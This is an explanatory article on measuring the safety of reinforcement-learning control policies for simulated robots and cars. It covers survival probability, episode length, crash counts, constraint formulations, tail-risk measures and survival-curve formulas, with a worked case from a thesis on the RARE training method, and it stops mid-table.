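# Survival probability, episode length and cumulative crashes as safety measures for learned control policies

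## Policies, episodes and the three measures

A learned control policy is a rule, worked out by a computer through trial and error, that uses sensor readings to choose a machine's next movement. Researchers train such policies for simulated cars, drones and robots, and often judge their safety by three numbers. Survival probability is the chance that a run reaches its time limit without a crash. Episode length is the average number of steps in a run. Cumulative crashes are the total number of crashes over a stated period, usually the whole of training. All three are easy to log but also easy to misread, mainly because they often describe different things. Survival probability usually describes a finished policy, cumulative crashes usually describe the training that produced it, and episode length can describe either.

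### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning trains these policies by trial and error. At each time step the policy receives an observation, such as speed and distance to nearby obstacles, and picks an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a reward, a number the designer has defined to be high when the task goes well. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces every such problem to three signals between the learner and its environment: actions, states and rewards. An episode is one run from a starting state to its end, and its return is the total reward it yields. Training consists of running many episodes and adjusting the policy, usually a neural network, to raise the expected return. Most algorithms discount future rewards, so that a reward k steps ahead counts only γᵏ times its value, with γ a little below 1. They therefore maximize a quantity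 somewhat different from the undiscounted total. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a book-length introduction to the algorithms.

An episode stops either when it reaches a state that ends the task, such as a goal or a failure, or when it reaches the experimenter's limit on the number of steps. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, a guide to a widely used programming interface for these environments, calls the first case "terminated" and the second "truncated". For safety measurement, truncation is often the good ending, because the policy was still driving when it reached the limit.

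Many parts of training are random, including the initial network weights and the exploratory actions. The training seed is the random starting point of one training run. Different seeds give different policies, sometimes very different ones, even with the same algorithm and task. During training, the experimenter saves copies of the policy, called checkpoints.

During training, the policy keeps changing, and some of its actions are chosen partly at random to reveal their effects. Some crashes result from this exploration. Each training crash counts against the policy in force at that moment, and many of those policies no longer exist by the end. In testing, the experimenter freezes one checkpoint and runs it many times with no further learning, so every crash counts against a policy that somebody might use.

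### Costs and budgets

A designer who wants safe behavior can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever something goes wrong, but then has to decide how much reward a violation is worth. Constrained reinforcement learning avoids that exchange rate by keeping a second signal, the cost, apart from the reward. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, the paper that introduced a widely used set of test environments, give the standard form: among all policies π, find the one that

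maximizes E[return under π], subject to E[cost under π] ≤ b.

Here E is the average over episodes and b is the budget. A problem can have several kinds of cost, each with its own budget, and the formal version discounts costs the same way as rewards.

The constraint limits average cost, so a policy can satisfy it and still enter a forbidden zone in every episode. If each step in the zone adds 1 to the cost and the budget is 25 per episode, a policy that spends 20 steps there in every episode meets the constraint. If instead any violation adds 1 and ends the episode immediately, the episode cost is either 0 or 1. Its undiscounted average is then the probability of crashing, and a budget of 0.1 requires a survival probability of at least 0.9. Average episode cost and survival probability give the same information in this case, but not when an episode can continue after a violation.

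### The measures on a small example

In one example task, a simulated car drives in episodes that end only when it crashes or reaches the time limit of 1,000 steps. An experimenter freezes one checkpoint, runs ten test episodes, and records how many steps each lasted and why it ended.

| Test episode | Steps | Ended by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | time limit |
| 2 | 1,000 | time limit |
| 3 | 240 | crash |
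| 4 | 1,000 | time limit |
| 5 | 870 | crash |
| 6 | 1,000 | time limit |
| 7 | 1,000 | time limit |
| 8 | 55 | crash |
| 9 | 1,000 | time limit |
| 10 | 635 | crash |

Six of the ten episodes reached the limit without a crash, so the estimated survival probability is 6/10 = 0.6. The six survivors ran for 6,000 steps in total and the four crashed runs for 1,800, so the mean episode length is 7,800/10 = 780 steps. The survivors count as 1,000 steps each, although nobody knows how long they would have lasted without the limit. Both numbers therefore depend on the time limit and mean little unless it is stated. The column for the cause of the ending is also needed, because a car that crashes on step 1,000 has the maximum episode length but did not survive.

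Crash timing affects episode length but not survival probability. If all four crashes had come at step 50, episode length would fall to 620, while survival probability would still be 0.6.

Cumulative crashes come from a different record, the training log. Suppose the same car trained for 250,000 steps and the experimenter tallied its episodes every 50,000 steps.

| Training steps so far | Episodes in this block | Crashes in this block | Cumulative crashes |
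|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 400 | 390 | 390 |
| 100,000 | 160 | 130 | 520 |
| 150,000 | 90 | 60 | 580 |
| 200,000 | 70 | 32 | 612 |
| 250,000 | 64 | 24 | 636 |

There were 636 crashes in total, 390 of them (about 61%) in the first fifth of training. Over the whole log, only 19% of episodes ended without a crash. In the last block, 40 of 64 did (about 63%), which is close to the result from the ten test episodes. There were also fewer episodes as they became longer, so crashes per thousand steps and crashes per episode would show different rates of improvement.

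Recent papers report similar measures. *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation* (2026), on drone flight, reports success rate, collision rate, average return and average episode length, all from test episodes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) reports collisions during training separately from the deployed policy's collision rate. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (Fischer, Steiner and colleagues, 2023), also on highway driving, reports whether each episode ended in a collision or road exit, the number of such events per step, the number of steps per episode up to a limit of 400, return and average speed.

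Measures with similar names can have different definitions. *Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2026) counts a run as a failure if it reaches its 50-step limit before every vehicle has crossed. A survival probability would count the same run as a success if no vehicle had crashed.

### A worked case: Scherer's thesis

Scherer's (2025) bachelor's thesis at Saarland University, *Lifting the RARE Algorithm to Continuous State and Action Spaces*, uses all three measures and describes its set-up in enough detail to check what they mean. Scherer asked whether a training method called RARE makes the finished policy safer when the policy controls a robot through continuous values, such as an exact amount of thrust, instead of choosing from a short list of moves. Scherer recorded return and episode length in both training and testing, cumulative crashes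 only in training, and survival probability only in testing.

Scherer ran the experiments in Safety-Gymnasium, where simulated robots move around a flat area with obstacles, and used two of its robots. The point agent has one actuator for driving forward or backward and another for turning. The car agent has two separately driven front wheels and a free-rolling rear wheel, so steering and accelerating both depend on the balance between the two motors. Scherer expected the car to be harder to control.

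In the Circle task, the agent should drive counter-clockwise around a circle of radius 1.5, as fast and as close to the edge as it can. With (x, y) for its position, (u, v) for its velocity and r for its distance from the center, the reward at each step is

0.1 × (−uy + vx)/r × 1/(1 + |r − 1.5|).

The first fraction is the agent's counter-clockwise speed. The second equals 1 on the edge of the circle and shrinks as the agent moves away from it. Level 0 has no obstacles. Level 1 adds two boundary walls, to the left and right, at 1.125 units from the center, and level 2 adds two more at the top and bottom. The circle's radius is 1.5 units, so a full lap along its edge, which would give the most reward, crosses the walls. This conflict between reward and safety is deliberate. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Circle* page, the time limit is 500 steps.

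In the Goal task, the agent drives to a small green target, and a new target appears elsewhere each time it arrives. It earns reward for the distance it closes and a bonus of 1 for each target. Level 0 has no other objects. Level 1 has eight hazard zones, small circles that the agent must not touch, and one vase, which slows the agent down, though touching it is not a violation. Level 2 has ten hazard zones and ten vases, and touching a vase also counts as a violation. The area in which the objects appear grows with each level, according to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page. The time limit is 1,000 steps.

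By default, Safety-Gymnasium records a cost at each violation and continues the episode. Scherer changed this so that any cost ends the episode, reasoning that violations in these two tasks represent failures that would be unacceptable on a real robot. Every violation is therefore a crash as defined in the toy example. Neither task has a final goal, so an episode can end only at a crash or at the time limit. Level 0 has nothing to crash into, so its survival probability is 1 by construction.

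With this change, a crash under the original reward brings no penalty beyond the loss of the reward the policy would have earned later in the episode. Scherer therefore repeated the experiments at levels 1 and 2 with a "shaped" reward that subtracts 2.5 at each crash. The Goal task also has a "sparse" reward, which keeps that penalty, drops the reward for closing distance and gives 1, 5 or 10 per target. Training lasted one million steps for Circle under the original reward and five million steps in all other cases.

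Scherer compared two standard algorithms with versions that add RARE. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) gathers episodes with the current policy, learns from them and then discards them. It limits the size of each update so that one bad batch of experience cannot ruin the policy. Soft actor-critic (SAC) stores past experience in a replay buffer and keeps learning from it long after the policy has changed. It maximizes return plus a bonus for randomness in its actions, which keeps it exploring.

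RARE is an addition to algorithms like these. Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025) developed it on grid-based driving and navigation puzzles in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*. During training, it archives situations the agent has visited. At regular intervals (every 50,000 steps in Scherer's runs), it pauses learning and tests the current policy from each archived situation. The estimated regret for a situation is the gap between the best result so far and the current one, and it measures how much the policy could still gain there. The variant RAREID starts more training episodes in situations with high regret. RAREPR picks its archived starting points evenly, but replays experience from high-regret starts more often. Gros and colleagues call the approach "risk-confronting exploration" because it returns the agent to dangerous situations,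 while other safe-learning methods keep it away from them. Scherer combined RAREID with PPO and SAC, but RAREPR only with SAC, because PPO has no replay buffer.

Scherer's version defines regret in terms of return, not survival. The risky states that RARE restarts from are therefore those where the policy gets less return than it could, which will often, though not always, be close to a crash. RARE starts many training episodes in awkward positions, while plain PPO and SAC always start at the center of the map, so the methods' crash totals and episode lengths in training come from different starting conditions. Scherer expected RARE to look worse in training for this reason. In testing, every policy starts from the center.

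Scherer saved a checkpoint every 50,000 steps and tested the one with the highest training reward, so safety did not directly affect the selection. The test procedure, deep statistical model checking, runs the frozen policy in simulation until the estimates are precise enough. Scherer required at least 100 episodes and allowed an error of 0.1 in survival probability and 25 steps in episode length.

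The study's main weakness is its small number of training runs. Scherer trained five seeds per algorithm in the Circle task, which gives a rough idea of how much the results vary between runs, but had time for only one per algorithm in the Goal task. Any gap between two algorithms in the Goal task may therefore come from a lucky or unlucky seed, so Scherer makes no claim about average performance there. Running more test episodes would not have helped, because that makes the estimate for a single policy more precise without showing how much results vary between seeds.

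## Choosing what counts as a crash and whether it ends the episode

Scherer made every violation end the episode, whereas Safety-Gymnasium by default records a cost and continues the episode. This choice affects all three measures. An evaluator has to make it, and decide which events count as violations, before collecting any data. No single choice suits every task, but numbers from two papers are comparable only if both papers state which events count as violations and whether they end the episode.

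Most studies define violations through unsafe states, such as overlapping a hazard zone or leaving the road, but a list of unsafe states can miss some failures. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) gives the example of a vehicle whose average speed over some period exceeds a limit. To cover such failures, the paper labels whole or partial trajectories (sequences of states that a policy passes through) as safe or unsafe. An evaluator who adopts such a rule also has to choose the length of the period and the step at which the violation counts as occurring, because episode length depends on that step.

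### One run under four counting rules

In an invented run, a simulated car has a time limit of 1,000 steps. It enters a hazard zone at step 301 and stays there through step 340. It leaves for two steps, touches the zone again from step 343 through 350, and touches another zone at steps 700 and 701. It is still driving at the time limit.

| Counting rule | Count | Episode length |
|---|---|---|
| The first violation ends the episode | 1 crash | 301 |
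| Every step in a zone counts | 50 violations | 1,000 |
| Every entry into a zone counts | 3 incidents | 1,000 |
| Entries fewer than 10 clean steps apart count as one | 2 incidents | 1,000 |

If the run stops at step 301, the log contains nothing about the other 49 unsafe steps, and a car that only grazed the zone would have the same record. If the run continues, every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so episode length no longer measures safety. Reaching the time limit also no longer means that the car survived. This run lasts to the end but counts as a failure in the survival probability because of step 301.

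Step counts depend on how finely the simulator divides time. At 50 steps per second, one second of contact gives 50 violations, while at 10 steps per second it gives 10. Incident counts are less sensitive to this, but they need a rule for short gaps, as the last two rows of the table show. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei), which introduced Safety-Gymnasium's predecessor, describes earlier studies that compared methods by how many times the agent entered an undesired state during training. That sounds like a count of incidents, but code that adds 1 at every unsafe step would count steps instead, so checking the code would help show which measure a study used.

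The difference can be large. In Ji and colleagues' benchmark results, plain PPO has an average episode cost of 420.3 when it controls a four-legged robot at level 1 of the Circle task. Under Scherer's ending rule, with a cost of 1 per violation, the average could not exceed 1.

A measure from 2024, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), partly solves this problem. It is the length of the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps in each episode, averaged over episodes. The car above has a longest stretch of 40, while a car that touched a zone on fifty separate single steps would have the same total cost of 50 but a longest stretch of 1. EMCC can therefore distinguish long violations from brief ones, which average cost cannot do. It does not measure how many incidents there were or how hard the car hit anything, and it is sensitive to small gaps. If the first car had also been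 in the zone at steps 341 and 342, its longest stretch would have been 50.

When testing a frozen policy, it is usually better to let the run continue after a violation and keep the full log, provided the simulator still behaves sensibly. The evaluator can later find the first unsafe step and compute episode length and survival as if the run had ended there, but cannot reconstruct the missing steps from a run that stopped. In training, however, the ending rule changes what the policy experiences and therefore what it learns, so relabeling the log afterward does not show what the other rule would have produced.

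### Reasons to end the episode and reasons to continue

The most obvious reason to end an episode at a crash is physical realism. A drone that has hit a wall does not fly the rest of its route, so a simulator that lets it continue produces data about a situation that will not arise. Ending the episode also gives every run a yes-or-no outcome, which makes survival probability easy to compute.

*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) argues that a learner has no need to practice what comes after a violation, because an ideal policy never breaks the constraint. In "binary" tasks, any violation makes the run unsafe, so the episode ends at the first one. "Budget" tasks tolerate some cost, so the episode ends when the total cost exceeds the budget. The paper proves that, in deterministic environments, the version with early endings has the same best policy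 as the original constrained problem, provided the reward at termination is low enough.

They also derived a bound on how much learning effort early ending saves in finite deterministic problems where the agent cannot leave the unsafe states once it enters them. With |S| states in total and |U| unsafe ones, the worst-case loss of reward during learning is at least |S|/(|S| − |U| + 1) times as large without early ending. If 500 of 1,000 states are unsafe, the factor is about 2. Simulated robots have continuous states and can often drive out of a hazard zone, so for those tasks the formula gives an intuition but doesn't predict the savings.

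The condition on the termination reward matters in practice. Under Scherer's original reward, for example, a crash close to the time limit barely reduces the policy's return. The shaped reward addresses this, though the theorem doesn't specify how low the termination reward must be. Tasks with negative rewards have a worse problem, because ending the episode at a crash can give a higher return than finishing safely. If a car loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal, crashing at step 10 gives a return of −10, while a safe trip of 200 steps gives −200.

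There are also good reasons to let training episodes continue. Sun and colleagues found that ending episodes early confines the learner to a small part of the environment, a problem they call limited state visitation, and they had to modify the learning algorithm to deal with it. *CaT* (2024), which describes a method for training legged robots, argues that if every violation ends the episode, the policy learns nothing about recovering from one, and that the rule can be so strict that it hampers exploration.

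The method in *CaT* is a compromise. At each step, it ends the stream of future rewards with a probability proportional to the size of the violation, measured against a running average of the largest recent violations. If that average is 10 units over the limit, a 2-unit violation is a fifth as likely to end the rewards as a 10-unit violation. As the robot improves, the average shrinks, so small violations become more likely to end the rewards. These terminations exist only in the learning calculation, and the simulated robot keeps moving, so "termination" in such a paper does not necessarily mean that the logged episode stopped.

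On balance, it is better to end the episode after an event that would stop a real machine, such as a collision or a fall, and to continue it through harms that build up over time, such as speeding or occupying a restricted area. Training and testing can use different rules, as long as the paper states both.

### What the safety requirement limits

A designer also has to choose which quantity the safety requirement limits. Ray and colleagues list several options, including average cost, the probability that total cost passes a threshold, and a separate limit for each state. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven formulations and prove relations between them. Three cover most of what an evaluator needs. With N for the number of unsafe steps in an episode, they are:

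- a limit on expected cost: E[N] ≤ b
- a limit on the probability of any violation: P(N ≥ 1) ≤ ε
- safety at every step: P(step t is unsafe) = 0, for every t.

Expected cost is the most popular target, largely because cost adds up over steps just as reward does. An algorithm can therefore subtract a weighted cost from the reward and learn in the usual way. Expected cost is a sensible target when harm is additive, as with wear on a joint, but a poor one when a single violation is a disaster.

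Limiting the probability of any violation to at most ε is the same as requiring a survival probability of at least 1 − ε. This constraint is the natural choice when a crash ends the mission, but it is hard to optimize directly. Wachi and colleagues found that most earlier work relied on approximations or assumptions such as known, linear dynamics.

Safety at every step is the strictest of the three. Researchers have used it with applications such as planetary exploration and medical treatment in mind, often aiming to stay safe during learning as well. Wachi and colleagues note that such strict requirements usually increase safety and reduce reward. In some environments no policy can meet them. A car in traffic, for instance, cannot prevent every collision that another driver might cause.

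Some of these requirements imply others. In any episode with a violation, N is at least 1, so

P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N].

A policy that averages at most 0.1 unsafe steps per episode therefore has a violation in at most 10% of episodes. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to show that a limit on expected unsafe steps is a conservative substitute for a limit on the probability of any violation. The inequality is useful only when the limit on expected unsafe steps is below 1. With the limit of 25 common in Safety-Gymnasium studies, it doesn't constrain the probability of a violation, which can never exceed 1.

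A low probability of violation does not guarantee a low expected cost. If one episode in ten has a violation and the car then stays in the zone for 500 steps, the probability of a violation is 0.1 but the expected cost is 50. Safety at every step implies that both the probability limit and the cost limit are met. When those limits are zero, all three requirements are equivalent, because an episode's total cost is zero exactly when none of its states violates the constraint, as *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out.

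If the first crash ends the episode, expected cost equals the probability of a crash. *Recovery RL* (2020) uses this equality to interpret its risk estimate, and its method switches to a separate recovery policy when that estimate is high. The equality holds only if costs are undiscounted. With a discount factor of 0.99, a crash at step 500 counts as 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, of a crash. A policy can therefore satisfy a discounted constraint during training and crash far more often in testing than the constraint seems to allow.

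Wachi and colleagues also describe a budget that must hold in every episode, not just on average. A policy that meets this budget also meets the average one, but it can still commit some violations. The policy can stay within the budget step by step if it tracks how much remains. If it has used 20 of 25, its next step can use at most 5.

Safety requirements also differ in whether low-cost steps can offset high-cost ones. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) contrasts a limit on the episode's total cost with a sum that counts only the amount above a threshold at each step. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and two steps have costs of 0 and 0.4. The total of 0.4 equals that of two steps at the threshold, so it doesn't violate the limit. The step-wise sum is 0.2, because the first step's zero cost can't offset the second step's excess.

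### How often and how badly

When episodes continue after a violation, an evaluator can measure severity as well as frequency. Let C be the total cost of an episode and b the budget. Three measures are useful alongside the mean:

- The violation rate is the share of episodes in which C exceeds b.
- The excess cost is the average of max(0, C − b) over all episodes, so an episode within budget contributes zero.
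- The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean cost of the worst episodes, here the worst 10%. With 100 test episodes it is the average of the ten highest costs.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, illustrate the problem with a policy that has no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10. That policy is in the second row below, between two invented policies with the same mean. The budget is 25.

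| Costs in 100 episodes | Mean cost | Violation rate | Excess cost | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in every episode | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0 in 90 episodes, 100 in 10 | 10 | 0.10 | 7.5 | 100 |
| 0 in 99 episodes, 1,000 in one | 10 | 0.01 | 9.75 | 100 |

All three policies stay well within the average budget. CVaR separates the first policy from the other two, but because it is an average, it cannot distinguish ten bad episodes from one terrible one. The violation rate can, and it ranks the third policy as much safer than the second, while excess cost ranks the third as slightly worse. Reporting the largest single cost as well would make the third policy's problem obvious.

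Measures such as CVaR add little to the crash probability if the first violation ends the episode. Each episode's total cost is then 0 or 1, and the CVaR of the worst 10% of episodes is ten times the crash probability, up to a maximum of 1.

Standard benchmark tables leave severity out. The main performance table of Ji and colleagues, for example, lists mean reward and mean cost against a limit of 25. To measure what such tables miss, Tetteh and Fleming trained five standard algorithms on Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 25, and tested each final policy for 100 episodes. All five algorithms aim to control expected cost. Three are "Lagrangian" versions of PPO, SAC and a related method, TRPO. These versions subtract cost from reward with a weight that rises while average cost is over the limit. The others, CPO and FOCOPS, build the limit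 into each policy update.

In every combination of algorithm and task they reported, CVaR was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. The table gives some of the navigation results and two from a later experiment on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with a speed limit. OQ-SAC is a method Tetteh and Fleming adapted to control the worst episodes.

| Task | Algorithm | Training runs | Return | Mean cost | CVaR |
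|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal level 1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| Goal level 1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| Goal level 1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| Goal level 2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| HalfCheetah | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 3,255 | 308 | 597 |
| HalfCheetah | OQ-SAC | 3 | 2,868 | 0 | 0 |

The title of the study fits only some of these results. In the initial comparison of the five algorithms, every mean cost was already over budget except CPO's at Goal level 1, where CPO barely did the task. A later experiment on a box-pushing task gives a clearer case of a hidden tail. OQ-SAC had a mean cost of 20 and a CVaR of 204 there, though its return was also close to zero. The highest ratio, 18.2, comes from a single training run.

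Tetteh and Fleming then tried to bring the tail within budget by tightening the constraints. In navigation they tested four approaches:

- predicting whether a violation lies ahead and pursuing reward only where the prediction is favorable
- giving the policy its remaining budget as an input and replacing reward with a penalty once the budget is gone
- adjusting the cost weight according to the ten most recent training episodes, with emphasis on the expensive ones
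- predicting the whole range of future costs from each state and penalizing the upper end.

None of the approaches worked. As the penalties grew, return at Goal level 1 fell toward zero, while CVaR stayed above about 130 and often rose. The two approaches that were also tested on a button-pressing task failed in the same way, with CVaR between 200 and 420.

The counting rule may explain why a robot that hardly attempts the task still has such high-cost episodes. A robot that stops inside a hazard zone adds cost at every step until the time limit. Tetteh and Fleming did not test this, but they plotted how cost built up under OQ-SAC, and violations accumulated over large parts of the worst navigation episodes. A count of incidents, or EMCC, would show whether the tail consists of many separate mistakes or a few very long ones.

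Tightening worked much better in locomotion, where cost is 1 for every step above a speed limit. On HalfCheetah and on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, OQ-SAC met the tail limit in every training run and kept a high return. On Hopper its CVaR was 1.0, compared with 97 for SAC-Lagrangian, and its return was more than twice as high. Tetteh and Fleming also got safe results from ordinary Lagrangian methods by training them with a lower internal budget, though with only one seed. The success therefore does not seem to require a special algorithm.

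Their explanation is that the tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. OQ-SAC stayed within budget in all HalfCheetah test episodes, with high return. On the button-pressing task, episodes with both properties existed but were rare, and only 7% of all test episodes were within budget. The pattern is plausible but is based on only eight tasks. Because every success was in locomotion and every failure in navigation, some other difference between the two groups could be responsible, and a one-seed test with different numbers of hazards did not settle this. Each CVaR figure also averages only ten episodes per training run, so the exact ratios are less reliable than the overall pattern.

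The frequency and severity of violations can also vary independently. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) studied policies that adapt to a new task using the record of their own earlier episodes, without further training. It compared a baseline, Safe AD, with A-Lag, which makes actions with high predicted cost less likely and adjusts the strength of this correction after each episode. On a four-legged robot with a hidden speed limit, the violation rate was 0.356 for Safe AD and 0.184 for A-Lag, but the excess cost was about 2.2 for both.

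The reason is an identity that they state in the paper:

excess cost = violation rate × average overrun in the episodes that exceed the budget.

When Safe AD exceeded its budget, it did so by about 6 on average. A-Lag had half as many violations, but they averaged about 12 over budget. On HalfCheetah, A-Lag exceeded its budget more often than Safe AD (15.8% of episodes against 12.3%), but by about 13 on average instead of 20, so its excess cost was lower overall. Its mean cost was also lower, so reporting only the mean would have hidden its more frequent violations.

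Which policy is safer depends on how harm relates to the size of the overrun. If any overrun is unacceptable, the policies should be compared by violation rate. If harm grows in proportion to the overrun, excess cost is the better measure, and by that measure the two methods are about equal on the four-legged robot. If large overruns are disproportionately harmful, A-Lag may even be the worse choice on that robot.

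Some other papers also report these quantities separately. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, report reductions of up to 74% in violation rate, 89% in the size of violations and 67% in average cost. These are headline figures and may not reflect the typical improvement on any one task.

### Near misses

When crashes are too rare to compare policies in a reasonable number of test runs, evaluators often add near-miss measures, such as the smallest distance to another vehicle or the share of time spent closer than some margin. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, gives the rarity of crashes as the reason for basing a safety cost on proximity in simulated driving.

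Tomashevskiy tested a filter that replaces risky actions before the car carries them out, and reported collision rate, "proximity risk" and minimum distance in four driving environments. The filter reduced the average collision rate from 0.082 to 0.007 and sharply reduced proximity risk. But minimum distance got worse in all four environments, dropping from 25.4 to 19.8 in the merging task, so the filter would seem to have made driving more dangerous if judged by that measure alone.

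Tomashevskiy interprets the filter as allowing close but manageable spacing and intervening only when an action becomes risky. That is reasonable, but proximity risk is not independent evidence for it, because the filter chooses replacement actions by minimizing predicted proximity risk. The collision rate is stronger evidence. Near-miss measures are most useful when the evaluator fixes the margin in advance and checks on some data that the measures rise and fall with actual crashes, and when the same quantity is not used to control the car.

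## How the three measures follow from one survival curve

When a crash ends the episode, survival probability, episode length and the number of crashes per step all follow from one curve. Let T be the step at which a frozen policy crashes, or would crash if nothing else stopped the run. The survival curve S(t) is the probability that T is greater than t. It starts at S(0) = 1 and can only stay level or fall. The hazard h(t) is the probability of crashing at step t, given no crash before it. A run that survives t steps has to get through every one of them, so

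S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

We can also compute the hazard from the survival curve, using h(t) = 1 − S(t)/S(t − 1). If the curve drops from 0.90 to 0.81 in one step, the hazard at that step is 0.1. The survival probability of an evaluation with time limit H is S(H), the last value on the curve. The formulas below assume that only a crash or the time limit can end an episode, as in Scherer's tests.

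### Episode length as the area under the curve

An episode includes step t + 1 only if the policy has not crashed by step t, which has probability S(t). Adding these probabilities over all the steps an episode could include gives the mean number of steps:

episode length = S(0) + S(1) + … + S(H − 1).

In the earlier car example, four of the ten test episodes crashed, at steps 55, 240, 635 and 870. The estimated survival curve is 1 for the first 55 steps, 0.9 for the next 185, 0.8 for the next 395, 0.7 for the next 235 and 0.6 for the last 130. The area under it is 55 + 166.5 + 316 + 164.5 + 78 = 780 steps, which matches the mean episode length calculated earlier. Statisticians call this area the restricted mean survival time. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses it to measure how many steps language-model agents take on average before making a claim, which can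 end a 20-step episode early.

Since the curve never rises, every term in the sum lies between S(H) and 1. Mean episode length therefore lies between about S(H) × H and H. (The exact lower limit is 1 + (H − 1) × S(H), because every episode lasts at least one step.) If the survival probability over 1,000 steps is 0.99, the mean length is at least 990. But a policy with a mean length of 990 can have a survival probability of zero, because it may crash at step 990 in every episode.

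The two numbers together also give the average step at which the crashed runs ended:

mean crash step = (episode length − S(H) × H) / (1 − S(H)).

For the ten test episodes, this is (780 − 600)/0.4 = 450. A reader can do the same calculation for any paper that reports survival probability, episode length and the time limit, even if the paper does not plot the curve.

### Crashes per step

Suppose the frozen policy keeps driving and starts a new episode whenever one ends. After k episodes, it has crashed about k × (1 − S(H)) times and driven about k × (episode length) steps. Dividing one by the other gives

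crashes per step = (1 − S(H)) / episode length,

and N steps of driving produce about N times as many crashes. For the car, the rate is 0.4/780, or 0.51 crashes per 1,000 steps, so 250,000 steps would produce about 128 crashes. The training log in the same example had 636 over 250,000 steps, because the policy was still changing and its early versions crashed far more often.

The crash rate is also an average of the hazard over step numbers, with each step weighted by the number of runs that reach it. It therefore depends on the time limit unless the hazard is constant. If most crashes happen just after the start, a shorter limit raises the crash rate for the same policy because there are more starts per thousand steps.

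Dividing the number of steps by the number of crashes gives the average number of steps between crashes. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), a benchmark for robot arms that move objects between bins, lists the corresponding quantity as the mean time between failures.

### Three policies with the same episode length

Three hypothetical policies each have a mean episode length of 800 steps, with a time limit of 1,000. The "early" policy crashes immediately in 20% of runs and never crashes in the rest. The "steady" policy has the same hazard at every step. The "late" policy always crashes at step 800.

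If the hazard h is constant, the survival curve sums to (1 − S(H))/h, where S(H) = (1 − h)^H. A sum of 800 gives h = 0.000464 and a survival probability of 0.63. The other values follow from the formulas above.

| Policy | Episode length | Survival probability | Crashes per 1,000 steps | Crashes in a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 800 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 250 |
| Steady | 800 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 464 |
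| Late | 800 | 0 | 1.25 | 1,250 |

The late policy crashes five times as often per step as the early one, and no comparison of episode lengths would show it.

The policies differ even more over ten times as many steps. The next table compares one run of 10,000 steps with ten separate runs of 1,000. It assumes that the early policy stays safe after step 1,000 and that the steady policy keeps the same hazard.

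| Policy | No crash in one run of 10,000 steps | No crash in ten runs of 1,000 steps | Crashes per 1,000 steps with the longer limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.025 |
| Steady | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Late | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |

The early policy would suit a robot that starts once and works all day, but not one that makes ten short trips a day, which would crash at least once on about nine days out of ten. The early policy's crash rate also falls by a factor of ten when the experimenter raises the time limit, even though the policy is the same. The steady policy has the same risk of crashing whether the steps come in one run or ten.

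If the hazard is constant, doubling the run length squares the probability of survival. The steady policy's survival probability of 0.63 at 1,000 steps thus becomes 0.40 at 2,000. The length at which survival is 80% is about a third of the length at which it is 50%, since ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a constant hazard as a model of how AI agents fail on software and research tasks, with length measured by how long a human would need.

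None of this can replace a test at the longer limit, because runs that stop at step 1,000 contain no information about step 1,001. Mathematical guarantees can also become weak over long runs. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) bounds the risk of a new policy by comparing it with a policy already known to be fairly safe. If the new policy is never more than α times as likely as the old one to choose any action, its probability of a violation over H steps is at most α^H times the bound for the old policy. With α = 1.01, that factor is 2.7 for 100 steps but about 21,000 for 1,000 steps. The new policy may still be safe over 1,000 steps, but the bound is then too loose to show that it is.

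### Does a constant hazard fit Scherer's results?

Scherer's results for the point agent at level 2 of the Goal task provide a rough test of the formulas above. They are for the sparse reward with 5 points per target and a time limit of 1,000 steps. The survival probabilities and episode lengths in the table come from Scherer's thesis, which does not compare them with these formulas. The other columns apply the formulas to those values.

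| Algorithm | Survival probability | Episode length | Length if hazard were constant | Mean crash step | Mean crash step if hazard were constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.71 | 794 | 847 | 289 | 472 |
| RAREID-SAC | 0.70 | 785 | 841 | 284 | 471 |
| RAREPR-SAC | 0.62 | 723 | 795 | 271 | 461 |

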